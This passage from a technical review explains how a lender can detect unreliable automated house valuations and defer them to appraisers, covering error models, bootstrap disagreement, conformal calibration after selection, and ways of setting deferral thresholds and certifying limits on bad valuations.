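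In *Residual Error*, Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether an image classifier would be right. They used validation images because modern networks make almost no errors on their training images. They found that large error-predicting models soon overfitted the small validation set, and they recommend stopping training early.

### The most powerful test and the diversity score

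In *Beyond the Norms*, Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) formalize the tolerance-based approach. They call a prediction bad if its error, measured either absolutely or relative to the prediction, exceeds ε. Their ideal detector flags an input x as unreliable when P_B(x), the probability of a bad prediction at x, exceeds a threshold γ. They prove that no other detector with the same false-alarm rate catches more bad predictions.

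The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in hypothesis testing. According to the lemma, the best test flags x when x is sufficiently more common among bad predictions than among good ones. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two frequencies is

[P_B(x) / (1 − P_B(x))] · [share of good predictions / share of bad predictions].

The second factor is the same for every house, and the first rises with P_B(x), so flagging houses with a high ratio is the same as flagging houses with a high P_B(x). If 10% of all valuations are bad and γ is 0.4, the test flags houses whose records are more than six times as common among bad valuations as among good ones.

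This result holds only for the true P_B(x). If P_B(x) is the same for every house, no detector can do better than chance.

In practice, the developer has to estimate P_B(x), and a poor estimate of the error distribution makes a poor detector. Altieri and colleagues try to compensate with a diversity score. They draw two errors, D₁ and D₂, independently from the estimated distribution at x and compute

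H(x) = E[h(D₁, D₂)].

If h is 1 when both errors exceed ε and 0 otherwise, H(x) equals P_B(x)², which gives the same ranking as P_B(x). A small neural network replaces this h and is trained to make H(x) low for the good predictions in the training data and high for the bad ones. If the estimated distribution rarely produces errors above ε, for example, the network can learn to treat errors just below ε as signs of a bad prediction. But h depends only on the two errors and not on x, so it can correct a distortion that affects all inputs alike, but not one that affects only old villas, for instance.

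They tested this on eight public datasets with between 308 and 11,934 rows, using a neural network as the model under test. They ran each dataset with absolute and relative errors, three tolerances for each, and ten random splits into 90% training and 10% test data. The baselines threshold an estimate of P_B(x), computed either from the distribution of the outcome, using the formula above, or from a distribution fitted to the errors. They estimated these distributions with simultaneous quantile regression, a conditional normal distribution, a mixture of normal distributions and a Gaussian process. The table compares the AUROC of the best baseline with that of the best diversity score at the widest relative tolerance.

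| Dataset | Tolerance | Bad predictions | Best baseline | Best diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 20% | 14.5% | 0.819 | 0.856 |
| Concrete strength | 20% | 13.9% | 0.746 | 0.774 |
| Naval propulsion | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| Power plant | 1.5% | 6.6% | 0.716 | 0.726 |
| Wine quality | 15% | 17.0% | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| Building energy | 5% | 10.5% | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Robot arm | 30% | 5.2% | 0.912 | 0.912 |
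| Yacht resistance | 20% | 39.0% | 0.972 | 0.962 |

The largest gain was 0.037 for relative errors, on Boston Housing, and 0.034 for absolute errors, on the naval data. On the wine data with a tolerance of 10%, the best diversity score was worse than the best baseline, at 0.596 against 0.618. These differences are modest, and each Boston test set contained only about 51 houses, around seven of them with bad predictions. The standard deviation between the Boston splits was 0.08 for the diversity score and 0.12 for the baseline.

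Altieri and colleagues also report the share of good predictions a detector flags when it catches 90% of the bad ones. On Boston Housing, with the 20% tolerance, the diversity score reduced this share from 46% to 34%. A lender with the same error rates would defer about 42% of its valuations instead of 52%, but would still send roughly two good valuations to an appraiser for every bad one.

Detectors built on the distribution of the outcome tended to beat those built on the distribution of the error. On Boston Housing, with quantile regression and the 20% tolerance, the outcome baseline scored 0.819 and the error baseline 0.655. This is weak evidence against modelling errors, because Altieri and colleagues fitted the error distributions to residuals from the model's own training data. They suggest that the difference may come from how the model is used in training. Residuals that are smaller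 on training data than on new data would have this effect. The diversity score has a related weakness, since it also takes its examples of good and bad predictions from the training data.

They also applied a conformal correction to the baselines, but it improved the AUROC in only 52% of 144 experiments. The correction is designed to give the right average coverage, whereas detection depends on how the detector ranks individual inputs.

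### Disagreement among refitted models

A developer can also look for unreliable valuations without modelling the errors, by training several versions of the model and measuring how much their predictions differ. This disagreement reflects only the part of the model's own error that varies with the training sample or the random seed, not noise uncertainty. If the deployed model values a house at 250 after training on few similar sales, the other versions will probably give widely different values, but if the model lacks an important feature, they will all give values near 250. An error model trained on held-out residuals can detect failures caused by a missing feature, provided that they recur in houses with similar records.

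Pugnana and colleagues use the bootstrap, which refits the model on random resamples of the training data. From the refits, they estimate the whole distribution of the error at x, including noise and bias, and defer the cases with the largest estimated variance. With boosted trees and a target acceptance rate of 50%, this reduced the mean squared error by an average of 45.6%. The error model fitted to training residuals reduced it by only 10.8%, partly because Pugnana and colleagues counted any run that missed its target acceptance rate as no improvement.

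The bootstrap also did significantly better than the cross-fitted error model in that experiment, but the two were indistinguishable with random forests. All models used their default settings. An error model has to learn from very noisy targets, so it might have gained more from tuning than the bootstrap.

The bootstrap takes more computation than an error model. Pugnana and colleagues use √n resamples, so 10,000 training sales mean 100 refits, and normally 100 predictions for each new house. A five-fold error model takes seven fits, and each new house needs only the valuation and one further prediction. The bootstrap also requires access to the training procedure, and a lender that buys its valuations does not have that access.

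To find out what leads to deferral, Pugnana and colleagues trained a logistic regression to reproduce the bootstrap method's decisions on house-price data. Shifting the houses' living area or overall quality changed the explanations most, and shifting an added random feature changed them very little. Larger living areas pushed the explanation towards deferral, which seems sensible for houses outside the usual range. But a logistic regression extrapolates in a straight line, so this does not establish that the bootstrap itself detects unfamiliar houses.

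### Errors missing from the training data

An error model can predict a large error only from patterns in earlier errors. The Oslo data contain no sales in Sentrum, so they contain no residuals from there. For a flat in Sentrum, a tree-based error model would predict the average error of the leaf the flat reached, which might be full of ordinary flats from the next district. Similarly, if all prices fall by 20% after training, the predicted errors stay the same because the houses' records do.

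Neural networks trained from different random seeds often make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so an ensemble may flag the flat in Sentrum, but it isn't guaranteed to. Tree models usually predict a constant beyond the range of their data, and refitted trees can agree closely there and all be wrong.

Developers sometimes create artificial errors when a model makes too few natural ones to learn from. Aboutalebi and colleagues did this by adding images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. On ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one of their classifiers was right 93.04% of the time. The best of five error models correctly predicted whether the classifier was right in 93.03% of cases, no better than always predicting that it was right. On altered images, the best error model scored 75%, while always predicting a mistake would have scored 70%.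 Accuracy is a poor measure when mistakes are rare, and these error models might still rank images usefully. But the results give little reason to think that artificial errors teach a model to recognise natural ones.

A developer can also give the error model the spread of an ensemble's predictions, so that it learns how disagreement within the ensemble has related to actual errors. Altieri and colleagues suggest a similar combination as future work. This relationship may still not hold for houses unlike any in the training data, so the lender needs a separate check for those.

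## Calibrating intervals before and after deferral

A lender can correct the average coverage of its intervals with split conformal calibration. This method checks the model against a calibration set of past sales, then adjusts every interval by the same rule.

### The algorithm and three common scores

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe split conformal calibration as a family of algorithms that differ only in their score, a number that is large when a price disagrees with the model. For intervals that miss a share α of prices:

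1. Fit the model on the training set.
2. Compute the score of each of the n sales in the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call this score c.
4. For a new house, return all prices whose score would be at most c.

Three scores are common for prices:

- The absolute residual, |y − f(x)|, gives the interval f(x) ± c. Every house gets the same width.
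- The scaled residual, |y − f(x)| / e(x), where e(x) is the error size that an error model predicts, gives the interval f(x) ± c · e(x).
- The score of conformalized quantile regression, max(L(x) − y, y − U(x)), gives the interval [L(x) − c, U(x) + c].

The last score is the distance from the price to the nearer end of the interval, counted as negative when the price is inside. For an interval from 180 to 240, in thousands of pounds, a price of 250 has a score of 10 and a price of 230 has a score of −10. The correction c can therefore be negative, which narrows intervals that were too wide.

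Suppose the lender has 19 calibration sales and wants 90% coverage. Then k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so c is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 6, the interval [180, 240] becomes [174, 246], and [200, 210] becomes [194, 216].

The guarantee follows from the earlier argument about ranks. The new price lies inside its calibrated interval exactly when its score is at most c. If the new house is exchangeable with the calibration sales and there are no ties, its score is among the lowest 18 of the 20 with probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Romano and colleagues prove that this holds for any fitted quantile model, so a bad model gives the lender wider intervals but does not reduce coverage below the guarantee. With fewer than nine calibration sales, k is larger than n, and only an infinitely wide interval has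 a 90% guarantee.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over houses. A lender normally calibrates once, so its coverage from then on depends on which sales were in the set. For independent sales with no tied scores, this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 19 calibration sales, there is about an 8% chance that coverage is below 80%. With 999 sales, it is usually within two percentage points of 90%.

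A single correction can also leave most of the misses on one side of the interval. Romano and colleagues describe a variant that calibrates each bound separately, using the score L(x) − y for the lower bound and y − U(x) for the upper one. A lender worried mainly about houses selling for less than their valuation could calibrate the lower bound alone, so that at most 5% of prices fall below it. This needs at least 19 calibration sales, because with 19 the correction at the 95% level is already the largest score.

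### Why calibration leaves the ranking unchanged

In the example with 19 sales, calibration widened the two intervals from 60 to 72 and from 10 to 22. Conformalized quantile regression adds 2c to every width, and the scaled residual gives each house a width of 2c · e(x), which is proportional to its predicted error. Neither method changes how the houses rank by width. A lender that accepts the 60% of houses with the narrowest intervals therefore accepts the same houses before and after calibration, so calibration does not correct a bad ranking.

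A threshold stated as a width needs to change after calibration. If the lender accepts intervals narrower than 65, it accepts the first house before calibration and defers it afterwards. With absolute residuals, all intervals have the same width and so give no ranking, and deferral needs another score, such as the predicted error.

The order can change if the lender ranks houses by width relative to price. Suppose one house has a valuation of 100 and an interval from 90 to 110, and another has a valuation of 400 and an interval from 350 to 450. The relative widths are 20% and 25%. A correction that extends both intervals by 20 on each side changes the relative widths to 60% and 35%, which reverses the order. Using the logarithm of the price avoids this, because the correction then multiplies the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound by the same factor for every house.

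A negative correction can leave a very narrow interval empty. With c = −6, the interval [200, 210] would have a lower bound of 206 and an upper bound of 204. The lender can keep the original bounds for such a house, which can only raise coverage.

The choice of score still matters because it determines what the widths can indicate. Romano and colleagues compared all three scores using random forests in a simulation with uneven noise and some outliers. Coverage was between 91% and 92% for all three, but the average width was 2.91 with absolute residuals, 2.86 with scaled residuals and 1.99 with conformalized quantile regression. This is a single simulated example from the paper that introduced conformalized quantile regression, but it shows that scores with nearly the same coverage can produce intervals with very different average widths.

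### Average coverage and coverage for each house

Calibration guarantees only marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all houses. In *Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression*, Alaa, Hussain and Sontag (2023) expect coverage to fail where training examples are few, which is where a doctor or lender most needs a warning that the prediction is unreliable.

Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage at every input only by returning intervals too wide to be useful. Suppose one type of house makes up one in a million sales. A lender with 1,000 past sales has a 99.9% chance of having seen no houses of this type, in which case its data look the same whether they sell for £200,000 or £20 million. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for this type under every possible distribution would need an interval wide enough to include both prices, and any others.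 When the features include continuous quantities such as floor area, almost every exact combination of features is this rare.

The problem is easier under some assumptions, such as that prices change gradually with floor area, because the lender can then learn something about a new house from sales of similar ones. Quantile regression relies on patterns of this kind, so its intervals may have roughly the right coverage for many types of house, but calibration does not guarantee this coverage.

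Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026), in *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, show how much average coverage can conceal. They trained models to reproduce six quantities from a weather simulation, such as the rate at which cloud droplets merge into raindrops. They calibrated 90% intervals with absolute residuals and with conformalized quantile regression, using three types of model for each. Average coverage on the test data was 87.6% to 92.0% with absolute residuals and 86.4% to 90.6% with conformalized quantile regression.

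The methods had similar average coverage, but when Simm and colleagues grouped the droplet-merging cases by their true rate, the fixed-width intervals covered almost 100% of the small rates and far fewer than 90% of the large ones. Conformalized quantile regression stayed near 90% throughout. Its intervals were up to two orders of magnitude wider on average, so a developer who compared only average coverage and width would have picked the fixed-width method.

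When sales are grouped by true value, even perfect intervals fail this test for some groups. If 100 flats have identical records, a perfect 90% interval misses about the five cheapest and the five most expensive, so coverage among the missed flats is zero. A lender also does not know the sale price when it decides whether to defer. It should instead group past sales by something it knew at the time, such as the valuation, the district or the interval width.

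Some of the averages fell clearly below 90%, which Simm and colleagues attribute to sampling variability or mild violations of exchangeability. Violations seem likely, because the calibration cases came from the same simulated days in 2022 as the training cases, while the test cases came from 2023. A lender that calibrates on sales from the same months as its training data may see a similar shortfall. Weighted or adaptive conformal methods try to correct for changes between calibration and test data.

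### Calibration within subgroups

A lender can move from average coverage closer to coverage for each house by calibrating separately within groups, such as districts or property types. Alaa and colleagues divide the inputs into subgroups, calibrate within each one, and report the subgroup with the interval. A doctor, for example, could then judge whether the subgroup resembles the patient. The guarantee holds on average within each subgroup, but coverage can still vary between patients in the same subgroup.

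The lender should define the groups without looking at the calibration prices. If it based them on which calibration sales the model had predicted badly, the scores within a group would no longer be exchangeable with those of new houses. Alaa and colleagues allow the developer to learn the groups from the training data.

Smaller groups make the guarantee more relevant but the corrections less reliable. In a district with 400 calibration sales, the standard deviation of the actual coverage is about 1.5 percentage points. With 40 sales it is about 4.6 points, and with 19 it is about 6.5.

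Unlike a single correction for all houses, subgroup calibration can change the ranking. Suppose the correction is 2 on each side for terraced houses and 15 for old villas. A terraced house whose interval was 60 wide now has a width of 64, and a villa whose interval was 50 wide now has a width of 80, so the lender now accepts the terraced house before the villa. This is an improvement if the model underestimated the spread of villa prices, but with few villas in the calibration set, the difference between the corrections might be due to chance.

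### Why coverage can fail among the accepted cases

Calibrated intervals can have the right coverage on average and still miss too often among the accepted houses, because sorting by width favours houses whose spread the model has underestimated. Suppose all valuation errors follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 10, but the model gives half of the houses an interval of ±8 and the other half ±18 purely because of estimation error. Conformal calibration adds about 5.4 to each side, widening the intervals to ±13.4 and ±23.4. Average coverage is then 90%, but it is 82% for the narrow intervals and 98% for the wide ones. If the lender accepts only the narrow half, its accepted intervals miss 18% of prices instead of 10%.

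The effect can be much larger with other selection rules. Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, sampled 1,500 house sales and divided them equally into training, calibration and test sets. They fitted a random forest, calibrated 90% intervals with absolute residuals, and then kept only the test houses with high predicted prices. They repeated the experiment 500 times. In the most extreme case, the intervals covered only 61.51% of the selected houses. Recalibrating for the selected houses raised coverage to 91.43%.

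Bao and colleagues pooled the predicted prices of the calibration and test houses, found the cut-off that best divided them into a cheap and an expensive cluster, and selected the test houses in the expensive cluster. All the intervals had the same width, so this was not deferral by width. Errors are presumably larger for expensive houses, so an interval wide enough for houses in general is too narrow for them. The average width had to increase from 0.67 to 1.69, probably in millions of dollars, to restore the coverage.

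The table shows the results for this rule and two others that also select houses with high predicted prices. Each cell gives the coverage among selected houses, followed by the average width.

| Selection rule | Ordinary calibration | Stricter level for all houses | Calibration on selected houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of predictions | 75.2%, 0.67 | 92.4%, 1.31 | 91.1%, 1.23 |
| Test for prices above 0.6 million | 66.4%, 0.67 | 95.1%, 3.13 | 92.0%, 1.58 |
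| Expensive cluster | 61.5%, 0.67 | 93.6%, 1.87 | 91.4%, 1.69 |

The stricter level protects against the worst case, in which every miss falls among the selected houses. If the lender will select 30% of the houses, it calibrates all intervals to 97% instead of 90%. Misses would then be 3% of all houses, and so at most 10% of the selected ones. The intervals are wider than necessary if the misses are more evenly spread.

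A lender can't infer much from these results about how much coverage it would lose by deferring wide intervals, and coverage can also rise. When Bao and colleagues selected pairs of drugs and target proteins with high predicted binding strength, ordinary intervals covered more than 90% of the selected pairs, and recalibration made them narrower. Coverage can also be too high when a lender uses fixed-width intervals and defers the houses with large predicted errors. If the error model works, the accepted houses have smaller errors than average, so their intervals are wider than necessary.

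### Calibrating on the cases the rule would accept

The repair is to use only the calibration sales that resemble the accepted houses in having passed the same rule:

1. Fix the rule, for example to accept a house if U(x) − L(x) is below 50 before calibration.
2. Apply the rule to the calibration set and discard the sales that it would defer.
3. Compute c from the remaining sales.
4. Apply this correction to the new houses that the rule accepts.

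If the rule accepts 300 of the 500 calibration sales, c is the 271st smallest of their scores. In the example with normal errors, the correction to the narrow intervals is now about 8.5 instead of 5.4. The intervals become ±16.5 and contain 90% of the accepted prices. The lender should not apply the original rule's threshold again to the new widths, since that would be a further selection.

The guarantee is exact when the lender fixes the rule beforehand and bases it only on x. The lender then applies the rule to each house separately, without using its price. If the calibration sales and the new house were exchangeable before selection, those that pass the rule are still exchangeable. The same rank argument, applied to this smaller set, gives selection-conditional coverage of at least 90%.

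The lender can still aim for a particular acceptance rate by setting the threshold on the training data or on a separate list of houses without prices. But it needs enough accepted calibration sales. A rule that accepts 5% of 200 sales leaves only ten, which is barely enough for a finite 90% interval and makes the actual coverage very uncertain.

### Rules that depend on the data

Many lenders would rather fix the number of appraisals than the threshold. Suppose a lender can afford two appraisals for five new houses with interval widths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. It accepts the three houses with the narrowest intervals and defers the other two, so the cut-off depends on which houses are in the batch. Bao and colleagues handle this by keeping the calibration sales with widths up to 40, the narrowest deferred width, rather than 30, the widest accepted one.

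If a different house replaced the accepted house with a width of 20, the other four widths would still be 10, 30, 40 and 50. The replacement would be among the three narrowest if its width were below 40. The relevant calibration sales are those that would have been accepted in the house's place, so the right limit is 40. Bao and colleagues prove that, with this adjustment, the average share of misses among the accepted houses is at most 10%, provided that the data are independent draws from one distribution. The original procedure is also exact if the cut-off treats calibration and new houses alike, as the clustering rule does.

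The problem is harder when the rule depends on the calibration set in some other way, such as through the calibration prices. Bao and colleagues give only an approximate guarantee for such rules, with an error that shrinks as both the calibration set and the batch grow. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) gives a finite-sample guarantee for any rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration sales, as long as the data are exchangeable.

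Their method extends the idea of taking another house's place. For an accepted house and a calibration sale, the lender:

1. swaps the two, so that the old sale counts as new and the accepted house joins the calibration set with some assumed price y;
2. runs the whole selection rule again on the swapped data;
3. keeps the old sale for calibration only if the rule would now accept it.

After doing this for every calibration sale, the lender computes c from the sales it kept and checks whether the score of y is at most c. The interval contains every price y that passes. If the rule uses only the houses' records, the same sales are kept for every y, so one round of swaps is enough. The kept sales can change with y if the rule also uses calibration prices.

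For example, suppose the lender in the case with 19 sales accepts only houses whose calibrated intervals are no wider than 70. A house with an uncalibrated width of 60 has a calibrated width of 72, because c is 6, so the rule defers it. If the 17th smallest score is 5, a swap that removes a large score and adds a small one lowers c to 5. The house's calibrated width is then 70, and the rule accepts it. A past sale that the rule would defer when c is 6 can therefore belong in the calibration set for a particular accepted house.

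Jin and Ren show that the lender does not have to try every possible price here. A swap changes only one of the 19 scores, so c can move only to the next score up or down. They use this to derive a quick calculation that gives slightly wider intervals than the full procedure but keeps the guarantee.

A lender can usually avoid this difficulty. An ordinary correction doesn't change the ranking of the interval widths, so a threshold on the uncalibrated widths can select the same houses as one on the calibrated widths. If the lender sets that threshold using a separate list of houses, the simpler repair is exact. The swapping method is more useful when the lender has no houses to spare for choosing the threshold, or when the rule is complicated, such as one that splits a limited budget among houses with different appraisal costs.

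The guarantees also differ slightly. Bao and colleagues control the average share of misses among the accepted houses in a batch, counting a batch with no accepted houses as having no misses. Jin and Ren point out that this is too weak for a lender that values houses one at a time, as applications arrive. If the lender accepts one house in ten and every accepted interval misses, the average is still only 10%, but selection-conditional coverage is zero. Selection-conditional coverage is therefore the better target for such a lender.

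Even selection-conditional coverage is an average over the accepted houses, and an interval that misses by £1,000 counts the same as one that misses by £100,000. The lender needs a separate bound on selective risk to limit the size of the errors it accepts.

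## Setting the threshold for deferral

A reliable score ranks the houses by how reliable their valuations are likely to be, but the lender still has to decide which valuations to accept and which houses to have appraised. It can base the cut-off on the cost of an appraisal, the number of appraisals it can afford, or the share of bad valuations it will tolerate.

### A threshold from the cost of an appraisal

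Suppose the lender loses (y − f(x))² when it accepts a valuation and a fixed amount λ when it defers. Deferring one house does not change the loss on any other, so the lender minimises its total expected loss by choosing the cheaper option at every x. The expected squared error is the noise variance plus the squared bias of the valuation, so the lender should defer when

σ²(x) + (m(x) − f(x))² > λ.

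The houses in the earlier example sell within £5,000 of £200,000 but are valued at £250,000. Measured in thousands of pounds, the noise variance is at most 25, but the squared bias is about 2,500. With λ = 400, which corresponds to an error of £20,000, a rule based only on noise accepts these houses, while the full rule defers them.

Denis and colleagues compare σ²(x) alone with λ, because they derive the rule for an ideal model without bias. In practice they estimate σ²(x) by predicting the fitted model's squared residuals, and this estimate includes the bias if the residuals come from held-out sales. They also show that a wrong decision increases the expected loss by the gap between σ²(x) and λ. With λ = 400, accepting the prediction for a house with a variance of 420 adds only 20 to the expected loss, but accepting one with a variance of 2,500 adds 2,100. An imprecise error model therefore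 does little harm unless it mistakes very unpredictable houses for predictable ones, or the reverse.

Such mistakes are most likely where similar sales are scarce. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* deals with this by accepting a prediction only when there is good evidence that the variance is below λ. If the lender estimates the variance from m nearby sales with equal weights, and errors are normal, the rule becomes

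accept if the estimated variance ≤ λ · (1 − z√(2/m)).

With z = 1.64, the lender has at most about a 5% chance of accepting a house whose true variance is λ or more. The cut-off is 84% of λ with 200 nearby sales, 67% with 50 and only 18% with eight. With five or fewer it is negative, so the lender defers the house whatever its estimated variance. The lender would therefore defer a flat in Sentrum, the Oslo district without sales. However, hardly any house has close neighbours once the record contains many features, so the lender would need to measure similarity on a few important features.

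Squared pounds or dollars are hard to relate to a lender's accounts, and the absolute error is often easier to use. Suppose an appraisal costs $500, the appraiser is always right, and each dollar of error in a valuation costs the lender 2 cents on average. Deferral pays when

0.02 × (expected absolute error) > 500,

which means an expected absolute error above $25,000. For normal errors with a mean of zero, the expected absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The lender should therefore defer when the standard deviation exceeds about $31,300.

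The 2-cent figure is the weak point, since the threshold doubles if the true cost is 1 cent. Lenders also lose more from overvaluation than from undervaluation. If errors are symmetric, half of the expected absolute error comes from overvaluation, so a lender that loses 4 cents per dollar of overvaluation and nothing on undervaluation has the same threshold as one that loses 2 cents per dollar of error in either direction.

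### When the appraiser also makes errors

The lender should defer only when the model's expected loss exceeds the appraiser's by more than the cost of the appraisal. If the appraiser's expected error is $10,000 on every house, the threshold on the model's expected error rises from $25,000 to $35,000. But appraisers are probably also less accurate on unusual houses, and this can change which houses the lender should defer. The table uses the same costs as before.

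| House | Model's expected error | Appraiser's expected error | Loss avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraced house | $38,000 | $8,000 | $600 | defer |
| Unusual villa | $60,000 | $45,000 | $300 | accept |
| Ordinary flat | $15,000 | $9,000 | $120 | accept |

A lender that ranked these houses by the model's error alone would send an appraiser to the villa first. Accepting the villa's valuation does not make the loan safe, and the lender may still want to lend less against the villa or refuse the loan.

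With squared errors, auction noise adds the same amount to the model's expected loss and the appraiser's, so it cancels out when the two are compared. A large variance alone is therefore weak evidence that an item needs an appraisal.

To estimate the appraiser's error, the lender needs houses with both an appraisal and a later sale price. In the US, an appraiser who values a house for a purchase loan normally knows the agreed price, which may make these appraisals look more accurate than they otherwise would. A lender that already defers will also have few appraisals of houses for which it usually accepts the model's estimate, but it can order appraisals for a random sample of them.

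### A threshold from a fixed number of appraisals

Denis and colleagues consider λ hard to choose, and a fixed λ puts no limit on the number of deferrals. They prefer to fix the share of cases, ε, that people can handle. For a lender that can appraise 20% of its applications, the procedure is:

1. Fit the valuation model and the error model to past sales.
2. Predict the squared error for a separate list of applications, whose sale prices it does not need.
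3. Sort these predictions. With 10,000 applications, the cut-off is the 8,000th smallest.
4. Defer every new house whose predicted squared error is above the cut-off.

With the true variances, this rule provably gives the lowest selective risk of any rule that defers at most a share ε of cases. It is the same as the cost rule with λ equal to the cut-off, so the lender can use the cut-off to check its budget. Suppose houses just below the cut-off have an expected absolute error of $40,000 and the appraiser is always right. One more appraisal would then cost $500 and save $800, so the budget is too small. If the expected error is $10,000, an appraisal saves only $200, so the lender is ordering too many appraisals.

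When appraisers differ in how much they can improve a valuation, the lender should rank houses by the loss an appraisal would avoid. If appraisals also differ in price, it should rank houses by the loss avoided per dollar spent.

Ties can make it impossible to meet the deferral budget exactly. An error model built from a single tree predicts the same error for every house in a leaf. If the leaf at the cut-off contains 15% of all applications, the lender might be able to defer 10% or 25% of applications, but not 20%. *Distributional regression with reject option* (Dombry and Zaoui, 2025) breaks ties by adding a small random number to each score, which doesn't noticeably change the order of the other houses. A lender would probably prefer to break ties by loan size, because this is easier to justify to a borrower and directs appraisals to the houses where errors cost more.

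Dombry and Zaoui also extend the fixed-budget rule to models that predict the whole distribution of the price, F(u | x). They measure such a prediction with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the predicted distribution with the price that occurs. The best rule then defers the houses with the largest value of

∫ F(u | x) · (1 − F(u | x)) du.

This integral is half the average gap between two prices drawn independently from the distribution. For normal distributions it is 0.56 times the standard deviation, so it gives the same ranking as the variance. The rankings can differ for other shapes. Suppose one house has normally distributed prices with a standard deviation of £10,000. Another might have a serious hidden fault, so it sells for £200,000 with 99% probability and £100,000 with 1% probability. With prices in thousands of pounds, the variances are 100 and 99, but the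 integrals are 5.6 and 1.0. The variance is the better guide if the lender worries mainly about rare large losses.

### A certified limit on bad valuations

A lender might want to assure an investor that at most 1% of its accepted valuations are off by more than 20%. Setting the threshold from a cost or a budget does not guarantee this. Correct selection-conditional coverage does not guarantee it either, because an accepted interval can be wide enough to contain the true value even when the valuation is that far off.

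Suppose the lender fixes a threshold and applies it to a calibration set. The rule accepts 300 sales, and none of their valuations is more than 20% out. If the true rate of bad valuations among accepted houses is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This probability falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.99%, so the lender can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%. A single bad valuation among the 300 would raise the limit to 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the sales are independent and that future accepted houses come from the same distribution. It does not limit the size of the errors in the bad valuations.

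The lender must also choose the threshold without looking at these 300 errors. If the true rate of bad valuations is 1%, a group of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none. If the lender examined 20 independent groups, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one with no bad valuations. The groups accepted at different thresholds overlap, which lowers this chance, but it is still higher than 5%.

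The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%, and 300 sales without a bad valuation support a limit of only 2.0%. To certify a rate of 1%, the lender would need 597 such sales instead of 299. The lender can avoid this correction by choosing the threshold on one set of sales and certifying it on another.

The lender can also test the thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest to the loosest, and stop at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full 5%. The lender makes a false claim only if the first threshold whose true rate is above the limit passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The strictest threshold must still accept at least 299 sales to pass.

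*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) gives guarantees for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. One threshold determines which inputs to accept, and another determines how many labels to include. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must not rise as the set grows. For example, it could be 1 if the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues' transductive method chooses the acceptance threshold from the calibration inputs and the new input together, which keeps the accepted examples exchangeable. It then enlarges the label sets until the total loss on the m accepted calibration examples is at most (m + 1)α − 1, which keeps the expected loss on the new input below α. Their formula rounds (m + 1)α up to a whole number, which can let the expected loss exceed α by almost 1/(m + 1). This excess is small with hundreds of accepted examples, but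 a careful implementation should not round up.

The transductive method repeats the calculation for every new input. Their inductive method sets both thresholds once, from n calibration examples. It uses the fact that

selective risk = (average loss, counting deferred cases as zero) ÷ (acceptance rate).

The method adds a safety margin to the average loss and subtracts another from the acceptance rate. To allow for a search over K pairs of thresholds, the margin on the loss is

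√(log(4K/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. Because K is inside a logarithm, a wider search is fairly cheap. With 10,000 calibration examples and δ = 5%, going from 100 pairs to 10,000 raises the margin from 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of retinas, and both kept the average loss among accepted images below its limit. On CIFAR-10, with a 10% limit, 70% acceptance and δ = 5%, the inductive method had an average loss of 9.6%. This is surprisingly close to the limit, because even without a search, the published formula would require a calibration loss below 8% with the 10,000 calibration images available. The experiment therefore probably used smaller margins, so it is weak evidence of how cautious the formula is in practice.

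They leave regression to future work. A lender can use the same reasoning by counting a valuation that is wrong by more than 20% as a loss of 1, but it can reduce the loss only by changing which houses it accepts, because it has no label set to enlarge. The margins are also too large for rare errors. With 1,000 calibration sales and 20 thresholds, the margin on the loss is about 6 percentage points, so the inductive method cannot certify a 1% limit. The calculation based on counting bad valuations can certify that limit with the 597 sales mentioned above.

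### Forecast standard deviation

US mortgage lenders have long used a threshold on the predicted size of the error. Gordon recommends the forecast standard deviation, which is the expected standard deviation of the sale price around the model's value, as a proportion of that value. If it is 10%, about 68% of prices should fall within 10% of the valuation. In 2005, Freddie Mac's Home Value Explorer converted this figure into three confidence bands:

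- high confidence, for a forecast standard deviation of up to 13%;
- medium confidence, from 13% to 20%;
- low confidence, above 20%.

Gordon warned that some vendors based their confidence scores on less reliable quantities, such as the number of local properties or the range of neighbourhood values. Others reported a standard deviation that described how well the model's coefficients fitted rather than how accurate the model was on new houses.

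A lender can test the reported standard deviations on recent sales by checking how often a house's price fell within one reported standard deviation of its valuation. The share should be at least about 68%. Gordon also suggests checking 1.28 standard deviations, which should cover 80% of prices, and 1.65, which should cover 90%. The same test can include houses with different reported deviations. With 400 sales, chance alone moves the 68% result by two or three percentage points.

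For lenders that see only the bands, Gordon suggests checking whether 68% of prices fall within 13% of the high-confidence valuations. This test is much weaker than the one on individual figures. If a vendor reports a deviation of 6% for every house in the band but the true deviation is 12%, about 72% of prices fall within 13% of the valuations, so the model passes even though only 38% fall within the reported 6%. Even the test on individual figures does not check the ranking, because a vendor could pass it by reporting the same correct average for every house.

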